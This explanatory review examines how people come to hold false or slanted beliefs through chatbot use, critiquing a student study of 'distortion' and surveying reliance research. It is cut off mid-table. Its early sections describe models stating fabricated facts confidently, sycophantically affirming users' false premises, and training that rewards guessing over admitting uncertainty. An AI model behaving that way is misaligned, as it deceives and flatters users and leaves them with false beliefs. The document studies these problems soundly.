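# Forms of belief distortion and over-reliance in people's use of generative AI

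## What trust, reliance, belief and automation bias mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in reply to a request. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up, get advice and draft writing, and some of them end up believing things that are false or one-sided. A user may accept a wrong answer without checking it, ask a question based on a mistake, or absorb an answer's slant without noticing. Researchers who study the problem borrow much of their vocabulary from older studies of why people make mistakes by following machines in aviation and monitoring tasks. Writers use "trust", "reliance" and "over-reliance" interchangeably, and readers then take a measurement of one as evidence about another.

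### Where wrong and slanted answers come from

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It can write fluently on almost any subject, including subjects that the text said little about. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns regularities such as grammar correctly because they recur often, but one-off details offer no pattern to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, gives a rough lower limit for these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get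 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The later stages are supposed to correct this, but the usual grading makes that harder. Many tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who tune a model for high scores on such tests end up rewarding guesses. Readers get little warning, because models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Fluency here means how smooth, quick and easy to take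 in an answer feels, which doesn't indicate whether it is true.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The user may state the belief outright or imply it with a loaded question. Developers commonly refine a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program to score answers. They then train the model further to favour answers that score well. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the scores reflect that preference and the training amplifies it.

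Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of the training makes agreement more common if, among the answers a model might give to a question with a false premise, those that go along with the premise score higher on average than those that correct it. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of agreeing answers before the training. That product is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so there is little agreement to amplify in a model that nearly always corrects the user. Their definition excludes answers that would have been wrong whatever the user believed, because those show a lack of competence.

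An answer can be socially slanted without containing a false statement. Generative AI learns patterns from existing data, and its outputs reflect them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). If most surgeons in the training text are men, most stories a model writes about surgeons will probably feature men. Human feedback may add another slant. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic tilt in the learned score a "statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". They study the tilt towards agreement, but political or cultural preferences that raters share could plausibly enter the same way. One story about a male surgeon is unremarkable, because the slant lies in the proportions across thousands of answers, and any one user sees only a handful of them.

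### From trust to a false belief

Trust is an attitude towards a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study of AI advisers, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the observable behaviour of using or following the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, makes the same distinction. Believing an output is a further step, in which the user takes it to be true. Whether that belief is false depends on the facts, and whether the user still holds it afterwards depends on what else they learn.

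Suppose a woman out at dinner asks an assistant on her phone when the last train home leaves. The assistant gives the time as 23:40, but the timetable changed last month and the last train now leaves at 23:10.

She may trust the assistant and still not follow its answer, for example because a friend offers her a lift and she no longer needs the train. She may also follow the answer without believing it. She might suspect the time is out of date, but if her battery is nearly flat and nobody at the table knows better, she may plan around 23:40 because it is the only time she has. Ibrahim and colleagues allow for cases like this when they say that trust guides the intention to rely, but the wish to save time or effort also affects what people do.

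A belief may not last. She may accept 23:40 without question, then correct her belief when she passes the station at half past ten and reads the right time on the board. If she accepts the lift, she may never act on the answer but still repeat it to a colleague the following week.

A person may have held a false belief before consulting an AI system. Suppose a woman who has taken the same train line for years wrongly thought the last train left at 23:40 before she asked a system about it. A survey that evening would record her false belief and her conversation with the system. The conversation may have strengthened the belief, but it did not create it. To show that a system distorted what someone thinks, a researcher needs to know what that person thought beforehand, or what similar people who never used the system think. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a record of who copied which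 answer provides this information.

### Two versions of over-reliance

Over-reliance can mean accepting a wrong answer or, more narrowly, accepting a wrong answer when the person would have done better alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions from earlier work and uses the broader one.

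The train example shows how the two senses differ. If the woman would otherwise have gone by her memory of the old timetable, she would have missed the train with or without the phone, so she over-relied only in the simpler sense. If she would otherwise have checked the board, she over-relied in both senses. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a strict form of the narrower sense, counting over-reliance only when a person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched.

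Both versions are reasonable. The simpler one measures how many of a system's errors get past the user, which matters to a hospital or newspaper that counts on its staff to catch them. The narrower one comes closer to measuring the harm the system did. Readers can be misled when someone reports the first number and they take it for the second. The opposite failure, rejecting a right answer, is called under-reliance.

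### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Bengio and colleagues add that people who show it discount information that contradicts the output. It can lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on the aid's wrong advice, as when the woman turns up for a train at 23:40. It can also lead to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. If she had instead pasted in her plans for the evening and asked for a check, the reply might have corrected the restaurant's address but left out the engineering works that closed the line. She would have made an omission error if she took this to mean that the train was running and looked no further.

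It is more useful to separate over-reliance from automation bias, although some researchers treat them as the same thing, including Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Over-reliance is something an experimenter can count, and automation bias is one proposed reason for it. There are other reasons. For example, the woman with the flat battery followed a wrong answer even though she doubted it and would gladly have checked it. Counting the wrong answers people accept also captures commission errors but misses omission errors, because in an omission there is no advice to accept or refuse.

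### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. An assistant answers 100 questions, each with one right answer, and gets 20 wrong. A user reads each of the assistant's answers before giving a final answer to that question. The user's final answer matches the assistant's on 16 of the 20 questions the assistant got wrong and on 60 of the 80 it got right.

The user adopted 16 of the 20 wrong answers, so the over-reliance rate, in the simpler sense, is 80%. The user turned down 20 of the 80 right answers, so the under-reliance rate is 25%. The follow rate, which is the share of consulted answers that the user adopts, is 80% for wrong answers, 75% for right ones and 76% overall.

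That overall figure doesn't show how often people followed wrong answers. Someone given 100 answers who adopted 76 right ones and no wrong ones would also have a follow rate of 76%, with no over-reliance. The figure also doesn't show whether the assistant changed people's answers, because people sometimes reach the same answer independently. Measuring that requires an unaided baseline, meaning how people do on the same questions without the assistant.

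Three hypothetical users, Anna, Ben and Carla, all produce exactly the numbers above. Each rejects four wrong answers and gives the right answer instead, so each finishes with 64 right answers. They differ only in what they would have answered alone.

| User | Right answers alone | Right answers with the assistant | Errors the assistant corrected | Right answers given up | Switches when user and assistant disagreed |
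|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Ben | 80 | 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Carla | 40 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 24 of 48 (50%) |

Anna would have given the same answers without the assistant, including the mistakes, so her 80% over-reliance rate reflects errors that she and the assistant happened to share. Ben abandoned 16 right answers for wrong ones and would have done better without the assistant. Carla gained 24 points. She would have given the 16 wrong answers she accepted anyway, so she never over-relied in the narrower sense.

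The last column follows a definition from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's level of reliance as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The definition measures nothing when the two already agree. Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by accepted errors alone. For example, if Carla had copied the assistant every time, her over-reliance rate in the simpler sense would have risen to 100%, but her score would also have risen, to 80. They propose separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Ben has trouble with the choosing. He knew the right answer to all 20 questions that the assistant got wrong, so he would have scored 100 if he had chosen perfectly.

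Experimenters can get a baseline by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and then asking again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) credits a framework by Schemmer and colleagues with bringing this kind of comparison into human-AI research. However, asking for a first answer may itself reduce reliance. Ashktorab and colleagues list deciding before seeing the advice among the "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to make people think harder and rely less. Using a separate group that works without the assistant as the baseline avoids this problem, but shows only the average effect. If the assistant led people to correct ten errors and give up ten right answers, the score would stay the same and the assistant would seem to have had no effect.

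Both methods fit ordinary chat poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation may have no single moment of decision, and that a reply can be partly right, so a user may accept its general direction while doubting a particular claim. They also ask how to classify someone who agrees with a model's argument but does not take its recommendation. A follow rate would count that person as uninfluenced, even though the model may have changed their beliefs.

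## The student study that named three forms of distortion

*GenAI Distortion* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) divides belief distortion into three forms. The two researchers, who work at universities in Beijing, interviewed ten students about their use of chatbots, surveyed 999 students and ran an experiment with 175. They drew the three forms from the interviews. They used the survey and the experiment to test an explanation, that quick, smooth answers put users in a good mood, which makes them less likely to notice errors.

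The study has had little outside testing. Yang and Zhang posted it as a preprint in April 2024 and have not revised it. The preprint's record gives "Computers & Education; 2024" as a journal reference, but the journal does not appear to have published it. No later study appears to have reused its questionnaire. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, compared published questionnaires on how students engage with generative AI and did not include this one, but they excluded scales of AI literacy and attitudes and may have counted it among those.

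Yang and Zhang define distortion as a bias that people may acquire from the way an AI system's algorithms shape its output, so that their understanding departs from the normal one. This definition places the distortion in the user's mind, but one of their examples concerns only the output. They note that generative AI often uses male pronouns when it describes scientists and engineers, which may or may not give readers a false idea of who works in these fields.

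### Three kinds of episode

The ten students were between 18 and 30 years old and had all used generative AI. The researchers interviewed each of them online for 30 to 60 minutes, asking why they used these systems, what their experience had been and what leads users to develop distortions. Two researchers then separately labelled passages of the transcripts by theme and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They do not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to judge how clearly the themes stood out. Ten interviews can reveal different kinds of episode, but not how common each kind is.

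Trust-driven distortion, which the researchers call "trust bias", happens when people trust the technology and so accept its output without enough care about its accuracy. A 27-year-old doctoral student in education trusted ChatGPT on widely accepted facts, so he asked it a statistics question about β and B. These are easy to mix up because, in the output of common statistics programs, B is a coefficient in the original units and β is the same coefficient after rescaling. The answer seemed reasonable to him, but he later discovered in class that it was inaccurate, and it had led to errors in his assignments. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong, although their trust helped them when it was right.

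In misleading distortion ("misleading bias"), the user asks a misleading question and the system builds its answer on the question's incorrect assumption. A master's student in linguistics asked ChatGPT about deep learning, a method for training AI systems. ChatGPT gave her a misleading answer, and she believed it. She thought afterwards that she might not have described her question accurately.

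A question can lead to a misleading answer because it contains a mistake or because it is unclear. Suppose the woman at the restaurant asks why the railway has cancelled the 23:40, when it now runs that train at 23:10. If the assistant invents a reason for the cancellation, it has accepted her mistake. If she instead asks for the last train to Newport, and there are two stations of that name, the assistant may give her the correct time for the wrong Newport. The reply is true, but it leaves her with a false belief about her train. The linguistics student's account sounds more like the unclear question, although she did not describe what she had asked.

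The researchers include a second episode under misleading distortion. A master's student in computer engineering asked a question so complex that he could not tell the answer might be biased. He lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, which can happen even with a good question. He did not mention a false assumption or bad wording in his own.

Unnoticed distortion ("unconscious bias") happens when a user accepts output without noticing its social or cultural bias. A master's student in business administration used information from ChatGPT for an assignment on European cultural history. Her teacher criticised the essay for focusing too much on white culture and ignoring what other races and cultures had contributed. She said she knew little about the subject, was short of time and had not checked the information.

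### Sorting an episode

These definitions rest on different criteria. Trust-driven distortion depends on the user's attitude, misleading distortion on where the error came from, and unnoticed distortion on what the user was aware of. A single episode can therefore fit more than one of them, just as a car can be both red and second-hand. Four questions help to sort an episode:

1. What did the person believe before asking, and what did they believe afterwards?
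2. Did the question contain a mistake or leave something unclear, and did the answer build on that?
3. Did the person skip checking because they trusted the system?
4. Was the answer slanted, and if so, did the person realise it at the time?

The students' accounts don't cover the first question in any detail. For the other three, they give these answers:

| Episode | Fault in the question? | No check because of trust? | Slant that the student did not notice? |
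|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics question | None mentioned | Yes | No, the answer was wrong rather than slanted |
| Deep-learning question | Probably | Possibly: she believed the answer and did not mention checking it | None mentioned |
| European culture essay | Unknown | She did not check, but gave lack of time and knowledge as the reasons | Yes, until her teacher pointed it out |

The deep-learning episode could count as trust-driven as well as misleading. The essay is harder to classify. The student did not check the information, but people who are short of time may skip checking even a source they do not particularly trust. If she asked ChatGPT about the great achievements of European civilisation, her wording may have invited the slant, and the episode would be partly a misleading distortion. She may also have picked the one-sided parts out of a more balanced reply, or handed in the material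 without believing it.

Awareness doesn't work well as a criterion on its own, because anyone who holds a false belief is unaware that it is false, as the statistics student was until the class. The essay had a different kind of fault, which was what it left out. He could have found his error by looking up β in a textbook, whereas she might have checked every sentence in the essay and found them all true.

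Some false beliefs fit none of the three forms. For example, a wary user may ask a clear question, get a wrong answer and check it on a website that contains the same error. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) instead separates distortions caused by an AI system's outputs from those caused by changes in how people interact with it. Someone who gets used to receiving a finished answer might stop comparing sources, and Yang and Zhang have no category for that because all their forms concern what a person takes from an answer. *Learning by Chatting?* also defines distortion against an unaided baseline, which is how the same thinking would have turned out without AI. Taken literally, this definition would also include people whose understanding AI had consistently improved.

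Unnoticed distortion is especially difficult to study through interviews, because people cannot report a slant they haven't noticed. The business student could describe what happened with her essay only because she had noticed the slant after her teacher criticised it. If the teacher had shared the slant or read the essay less closely, she would have had nothing to report. Interviewing more students, or other groups of users, does not solve this problem. Experimenters can instead compare people who used a slanted assistant with people who did not, as later studies of writing assistants do. Interviews also miss trust-driven and misleading distortions that nobody has corrected, but a researcher can at least find those errors by reading the conversation and checking the facts.

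### Fluency and good mood as a possible cause

Some students linked their confidence in an answer to its speed or style. A doctoral student in psychology said that ChatGPT's rapid response gave him "a sense of authenticity" about the information. Others praised answers that sounded natural or were coherent and detailed. Yang and Zhang group natural language, smooth text and quick replies as fluency. One doctoral student in computer engineering had noticed that ChatGPT was occasionally inaccurate but still described its answers as consistently smooth, so some users can distinguish fluency from accuracy.

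The researchers combine two ideas from psychology to explain how fluency could lead to false beliefs. In the hedonic fluency model, people find things pleasant when they are easy to take in. In affect-as-information theory, people use their feelings as evidence when they judge something. A student who reads a clear, quick answer might therefore feel good and take that feeling as a sign that the answer is right, while a clumsy answer might make the student stop and think.

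In an older experiment that Yang and Zhang cite, people were more likely to judge written sentences true when the colour contrast made them easy to read. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies the same idea, that ease affects judgements of truth, to AI-written text. When its 81 participants had no other signals to go by, they gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing whether fluency made them believe the hallucinations would require comparing the same false statements in smooth and clumsy prose.

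Users can also feel good about a chatbot for reasons other than fluency. The linguistics student turned to ChatGPT after criticism from her supervisor, and its encouragement comforted her and made her more dependent on it. The business student valued being able to raise topics she could not discuss with close friends. Yang and Zhang count both as positive affect, their term for good feelings during use. If such comfort makes people more trusting, good feelings and distortion could occur together even if fluency had no effect.

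### The survey

An online questionnaire was completed by 1,062 people, and the researchers kept the responses of the 999 who passed attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. These students were between 18 and 34, and about two-thirds of them were men. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements, such as "GenAI presents information clearly", measured fluency, four measured positive affect and four measured distortion.

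The researchers took eight items for the distortion scale from a 2013 study of information distortion in online discussions, then deleted four that did not meet their criteria. They quote one of the remaining four: "ChatGPT has started to possess self-awareness". They regard all four statements as false, so stronger agreement gives a higher distortion score.

All three scales were about as reliable as researchers usually require. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, was 0.72 for fluency and positive affect and 0.70 for distortion, and many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum. Alpha is high when people who agree with one item on a scale also tend to agree with the others, but it doesn't show what the items have in common.

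Students who found AI more fluent also reported more positive affect, with a correlation of 0.633, where 1 is a perfect match. They also had higher distortion scores, with a weaker correlation of 0.326. Yang and Zhang then fitted a mediation model, in which one thing affects another through something in between. For example, rain may make people late for work by slowing traffic. If that is the only way it makes them late, rain should make no difference among people who face equally slow traffic.

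In the survey, fluency corresponds to the rain, positive affect to the traffic and distortion to lateness. The model estimated that a one-unit increase in fluency went with a 0.901-unit increase in positive affect. Among students who found AI equally fluent, a one-unit increase in positive affect went with a 0.542-unit increase in distortion. The indirect effect, which is the part of the link that runs through positive affect, is the product of the two:

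0.901 × 0.542 ≈ 0.488

The direct path is the link between fluency and distortion among students with the same level of positive affect. It was −0.034, not significantly different from zero, so positive affect accounted for essentially the whole link in this model. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect through positive affect was 0.258 to 0.879, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

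The same numbers could have other causes. People who already think ChatGPT is partly conscious may enjoy talking to it more and rate it as more fluent. Enthusiasm for technology could raise all three scores. So could a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements, because agreeing with any of the statements the researchers quote raises the score. The students answered everything in one sitting, so there is no way to tell what came first. Yang and Zhang cite this limit as their reason for running the experiment.

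Fluency and positive affect were also hard to tell apart. The link between them was strong (0.901), which suggests that few people in the survey found AI fluent without enjoying it, or enjoyed it despite clumsy answers. Researchers would need more of these people to find out whether fluency or positive affect goes with distortion.

### What the questionnaire measured

The example item, that ChatGPT is self-aware, is a belief about AI that people could have picked up from films, news reports or friends rather than from an AI system. The scale can also miss people whom AI has misled. The statistics, linguistics and business students could all have known that ChatGPT is not self-aware, and if they had also rejected the other three statements, they would have received the lowest possible distortion score.

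In a pilot study, Yang and Zhang found that the scale had a correlation of 0.712 with an existing measure of how far people attribute consciousness to language models. They took this as a sign that the scale was valid, because they count such attributions as a cognitive bias. The correlation is good evidence that the scale measures belief in AI consciousness, which is common. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes research in which most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more.

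Believing a chatbot is conscious could still matter here if it made people trust its answers. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that earlier research had left unclear whether it does. They also distinguish seeing a system as having experiences, such as emotions, from seeing it as intelligent. Someone could think a chatbot reasons well but feels nothing.

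Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, found that people's trust in an AI system can change separately from their beliefs about its mind. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine and tool videos affected people's trust in the models' output and their feelings about the models, but not their beliefs about these capacities. In a follow-up, the researchers measured reliance by having 604 people look up facts. The machine video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

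The distortion scores also differed between the two groups of students who rated the same four statements. The average in the survey was 3.59, on the agreeing side of the midpoint. In the experiment, before anyone had read a scenario, the averages were 2.60 and 2.42, on the disagreeing side. This gap of about one point is much larger than the 0.27 difference that is the experiment's main result. The researchers do not explain the larger gap. It may come from who took part or from how people responded to the online survey.

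Each student also received only one distortion score, so the survey cannot show whether trust-driven, misleading and unnoticed distortion are separate or how common each is.

Hossain and Nawmi did more to separate types of reliance on AI in academic writing. They defined four types in advance, wrote 20 items to measure them, and gave these to 382 undergraduates. They then compared six statistical models, including one that treated all the items as measuring one thing. The results favoured a model with five factors, because one of the four types split into deliberate use of AI and critical evaluation of its output. They also interviewed 14 of the students, with high, middling and low scores, to see whether how they described their behaviour matched their answers.

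The questionnaire measures reliance, not false beliefs. A similar questionnaire for distortion would need separate items about unchecked answers, faulty questions and slanted output. The items about slanted output would have the same problem as the interviews, because people cannot report a slant they have not noticed.

### The imagined conversations

Yang and Zhang preregistered their experiment and analysed the answers of 175 students. The students first rated the four distortion statements and judged whether five factual statements about AI were true. Then 97 of them read a paragraph with instructions to imagine a fast, smooth conversation with an AI system, while the other 78 read one about a slow conversation. The researchers assigned the paragraphs at random, and nobody talked to a real chatbot. Afterwards the students rated the system's fluency and their own positive affect, rated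 the four distortion statements again and judged five new factual statements.

The two paragraphs describe systems that differ in answer quality as well as speed. The fast system is described as a smart assistant that gives "detailed, precise answers". The slow system struggles to understand what the user needs, and its answers are sometimes "not detailed or accurate enough". A student who thought more highly of the fast system may just have been responding to its better answers.

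The instructions created another problem. After the students read the paragraph, the researchers told them to judge the statements based on the imagined scenario. One of the factual statements was that generative AI can make accurate decisions without human intervention. A student who had just read about a system with precise answers might reasonably have agreed because the statement fit that imaginary system, even if their opinion of real AI systems had not changed.

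The fast group reported more positive affect than the slow group (3.31 against 2.89). Its distortion score was also significantly higher (2.57 against 2.30). On the factual statements the fast group made an average of 1.30 errors and the slow group 1.19, which was not a significant difference. The scores from before the scenario make the result for distortion look weaker:

| Measure | Group | Before | After | Change |
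|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion score (1 to 5) | Fast | 2.60 | 2.57 | −0.03 |
| Distortion score (1 to 5) | Slow | 2.42 | 2.30 | −0.12 |
| Errors on five factual statements | Fast | 0.48 | 1.30 | +0.82 |
| Errors on five factual statements | Slow | 0.28 | 1.19 | +0.91 |

The fast group already had the higher distortion score before the students read the scenarios. The gap then grew only from 0.18 to 0.27, because the slow group's score fell while the fast group's hardly changed. Imagining a fast conversation therefore did not make students agree more with statements such as the one about self-awareness. If the scenarios had any effect, reading about a slow, clumsy system may have made students a little more sceptical.

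Yang and Zhang do not report testing whether the two groups' changes differed. Based on a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores, a difference of 0.09 would be statistically significant only if the students' first and second ratings had a correlation above about 0.9, which would be unusually high for a four-item scale.

Both groups made more than twice as many errors on the factual statements the second time, even though the researchers had balanced the two sets for difficulty. Fast replies cannot be the reason, since errors rose slightly more among students who had imagined slow ones. The change in the instructions may have confused people, or the second set may still have been harder.

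The best support for the researchers' explanation comes from a second mediation analysis, which accounts for earlier distortion scores. It found a small indirect effect of 0.051 on distortion scores through positive affect, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.121, but no significant indirect effect on factual errors. The random assignment shows that the scenarios changed how students felt, but not that those feelings raised distortion scores, because the researchers did not assign feelings at random. Students who reported more positive affect may have agreed more with the distortion statements for another reason, such as a general tendency to agree.

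### Experiments with real delays

Other researchers have varied how quickly real systems reply, and some of their results support the idea that people enjoy fast replies. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made conversations less engaging, left people with a worse impression and made the virtual agents seem less competent. Of the 54 participants, 31 preferred the shortest delay, 1.5 seconds.

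However, faster replies don't always make a better impression. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer, and the text then appeared at the same speed for all groups. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the other two groups did (5.76 out of 7, against 6.09 and 6.11), and less useful than the 9-second group did. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

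Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared how people judged the same text when it appeared in different ways. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which the visitor watched appear as the model wrote it, and displaying a stored answer almost instantly.

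Many of the stored texts were shown both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes (excluding ties) when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared at once. The site's designers had instead suggested that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. But among answers that visitors watched being written, slower ones did not win detectably more votes, and visitors who waited longer were less likely to ask a follow-up question.

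These studies measured people's impressions and choices, and the results don't show whether anyone came to believe something false. To test Yang and Zhang's explanation directly, a researcher could give people the same wrong answer at different speeds, measure how they feel, and then ask them about the subject of the answer. In the statistics student's case, the researcher would ask what β means.

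## What other interview studies find

If the three forms of distortion that Yang and Zhang found among ten students are widespread, people of other ages and in other countries should describe similar episodes. Most other interview studies include accounts of misplaced trust. Badly worded questions appear less often, mainly when researchers watch people type instead of asking them to remember. Unnoticed slant hardly appears, since people describing their own experience are unlikely to report what they didn't notice.

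### Errors that users caught

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about "deceptive" answers they had received. The researchers borrow the term "banal deception" from earlier work on media to describe false impressions that arise without intent to deceive. On this view, people rely on mental shortcuts, and an ordinary chat gives them little reason to stop and think.

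Respondents could pick several kinds of bad answer from a list. Over-simplified answers were picked most often (54%), followed by outdated information (47%), factual errors (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%).

These figures don't measure how common such answers are among users in general, because the researchers included only people who said they had already received deceptive ones. The figure for outdated information is also no longer current. When the researchers interviewed 12 of the respondents in early 2024, one complained that ChatGPT "can only give information up to 2021".

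An over-simplified answer can mislead by what it leaves out, like the essay on European culture, but the interviewees mostly complained about answers that obviously lacked detail. A civil servant said that ChatGPT "just came back with yes or no". People who can see that an answer is incomplete aren't absorbing a slant without noticing. The interviewees had more trouble with partly correct answers. A marketing manager asked for the leading thinkers in her industry and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

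After a deceptive answer, 54% of the survey respondents kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. In the interviews, eight people said they used it less for the kind of task where it had failed. Three carried on as before because their tasks were simple and they thought the errors were easy to spot. Most had tried to correct the system. Four saw better answers, always after giving explicit instructions, and five saw no improvement. A university lecturer started checking answers only after she first caught a mistake, so she could easily have missed earlier ones.

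A solicitor gave the clearest account of trust. He was the only interviewee who said he checked almost every answer in detail, yet he also said he would take answers on unfamiliar subjects "as the truth". Both statements could be accurate if he checks only what he knows enough to check. He said answers on unfamiliar subjects made him feel "incompetent", which sounds more like being unable to judge ChatGPT than being confident in it. Yang and Zhang counted a similar case, their computer engineering student, as misleading distortion, but people who cannot judge an answer don't clearly fit either form.

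### Students and young adults in 2023

Two studies recorded how young people treated chatbots in the spring and summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Those chatbots are now obsolete, so the studies are best read as accounts of that period.

For *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 students in the United States, 17 of whom were studying information science. The students were more likely to check an answer if the task mattered, if they could test the answer (by running code, for example) or if a professor had warned them about errors. They were less likely to check if they trusted the system or were in a hurry. Knowing the subject helped students spot mistakes, but it also led some to glance at an answer and move on.

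One student distrusted Google because it turned up people's opinions, and preferred ChatGPT for serious questions because "it's giving me a nonbiased answer". Someone who thinks a source has no slant has little reason to look for one, so this trust could let distortion go unnoticed, though the interview does not show that any of the answers were slanted. Another student was wary of bias after hearing that somebody had got Microsoft's chatbot to produce antisemitic statements, which are a much more obvious kind of bias than an essay that leaves out most of the world.

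Xu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *New contexts, old heuristics*, studied 52 people aged 18 to 24, half of them in Bangalore and half in the New York area. Participants kept diaries of online content they did or did not trust. The researchers visited them at home and later interviewed them again remotely.

Many participants chose to follow AI-made plans for improving their lives before comparing them with any other source, an approach the researchers call "testing to trust". Trying a diet for two weeks can show someone whether it is bearable, but it can't show harm that takes years to appear.

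Participants also tested the chatbots, usually on a subject they knew well. One physiotherapist, for example, first asked ChatGPT about physiotherapy. When the answer was good, participants often concluded that the system would be reliable on other subjects, including ones where they could not have spotted a mistake. This could plausibly lead to trust-driven distortion in careful people as easily as in careless ones.

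The study also describes something close to misleading distortion. Participants asked chatbots for "unbiased" help with big decisions about money or relationships, and the answers reflected biases in how the participants had phrased their questions. For example, someone who asks what they would gain by leaving their job will probably get a list of gains. The question asks for only one side, though it contains no false statement. If the user takes the list as a neutral assessment, they are misled without noticing.

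When participants caught an error, they often blamed their own question rather than the system. This makes it harder to identify misleading distortion from interviews. Without the original conversation, we can't tell whether Yang and Zhang's linguistics student was right to suspect her own wording or was making excuses for a chatbot that had answered a reasonable question wrongly.

### Watching people ask about their health

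In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. Researchers can then see how participants word a question and hear why, instead of relying on what they remember weeks later.

*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with 15 adults aged 21 to 78, including a hairdresser, a fitness trainer and several retired people. Each participant imagined having two health problems, such as migraines or insomnia, and asked a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o about them.

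The sessions show several ways a question can misdescribe someone's symptoms. Eleven participants struggled to put bodily sensations into words. Seven were sometimes unsure of details such as how often a symptom occurred, and gave rough guesses because they noticed that the chatbot ignored any detail they left out. Three people who had never used a chatbot asked it to translate their descriptions into medical terms and then used those terms in later questions, so an error in the translation could affect every later answer.

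Partway through the conversation, six participants remembered a detail they had left out. Most found that adding it late rarely changed the chatbot's earlier explanation, and four started the conversation again. Misleading distortion can therefore build up over several exchanges, with no single question that the user would later recognise as the mistake. The researchers studied how people manage these conversations, but did not test whether anyone ended up with a false belief.

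The chatbot's questions also changed what people learned. Eight participants relied on its follow-up prompts to keep the conversation going. One had meant to ask about treatment, but "it asked me about my lifestyle, and I just followed that instead". Even if everything the chatbot told her was true, she may not have learned what she came to find out, a problem that none of the three forms covers.

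Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, measured whether people ended up with the right answer. They gave 22 adults four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments and let them use a web search engine, a chatbot running on the older GPT-3.5 model, or both. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after looking things up. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies.

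| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
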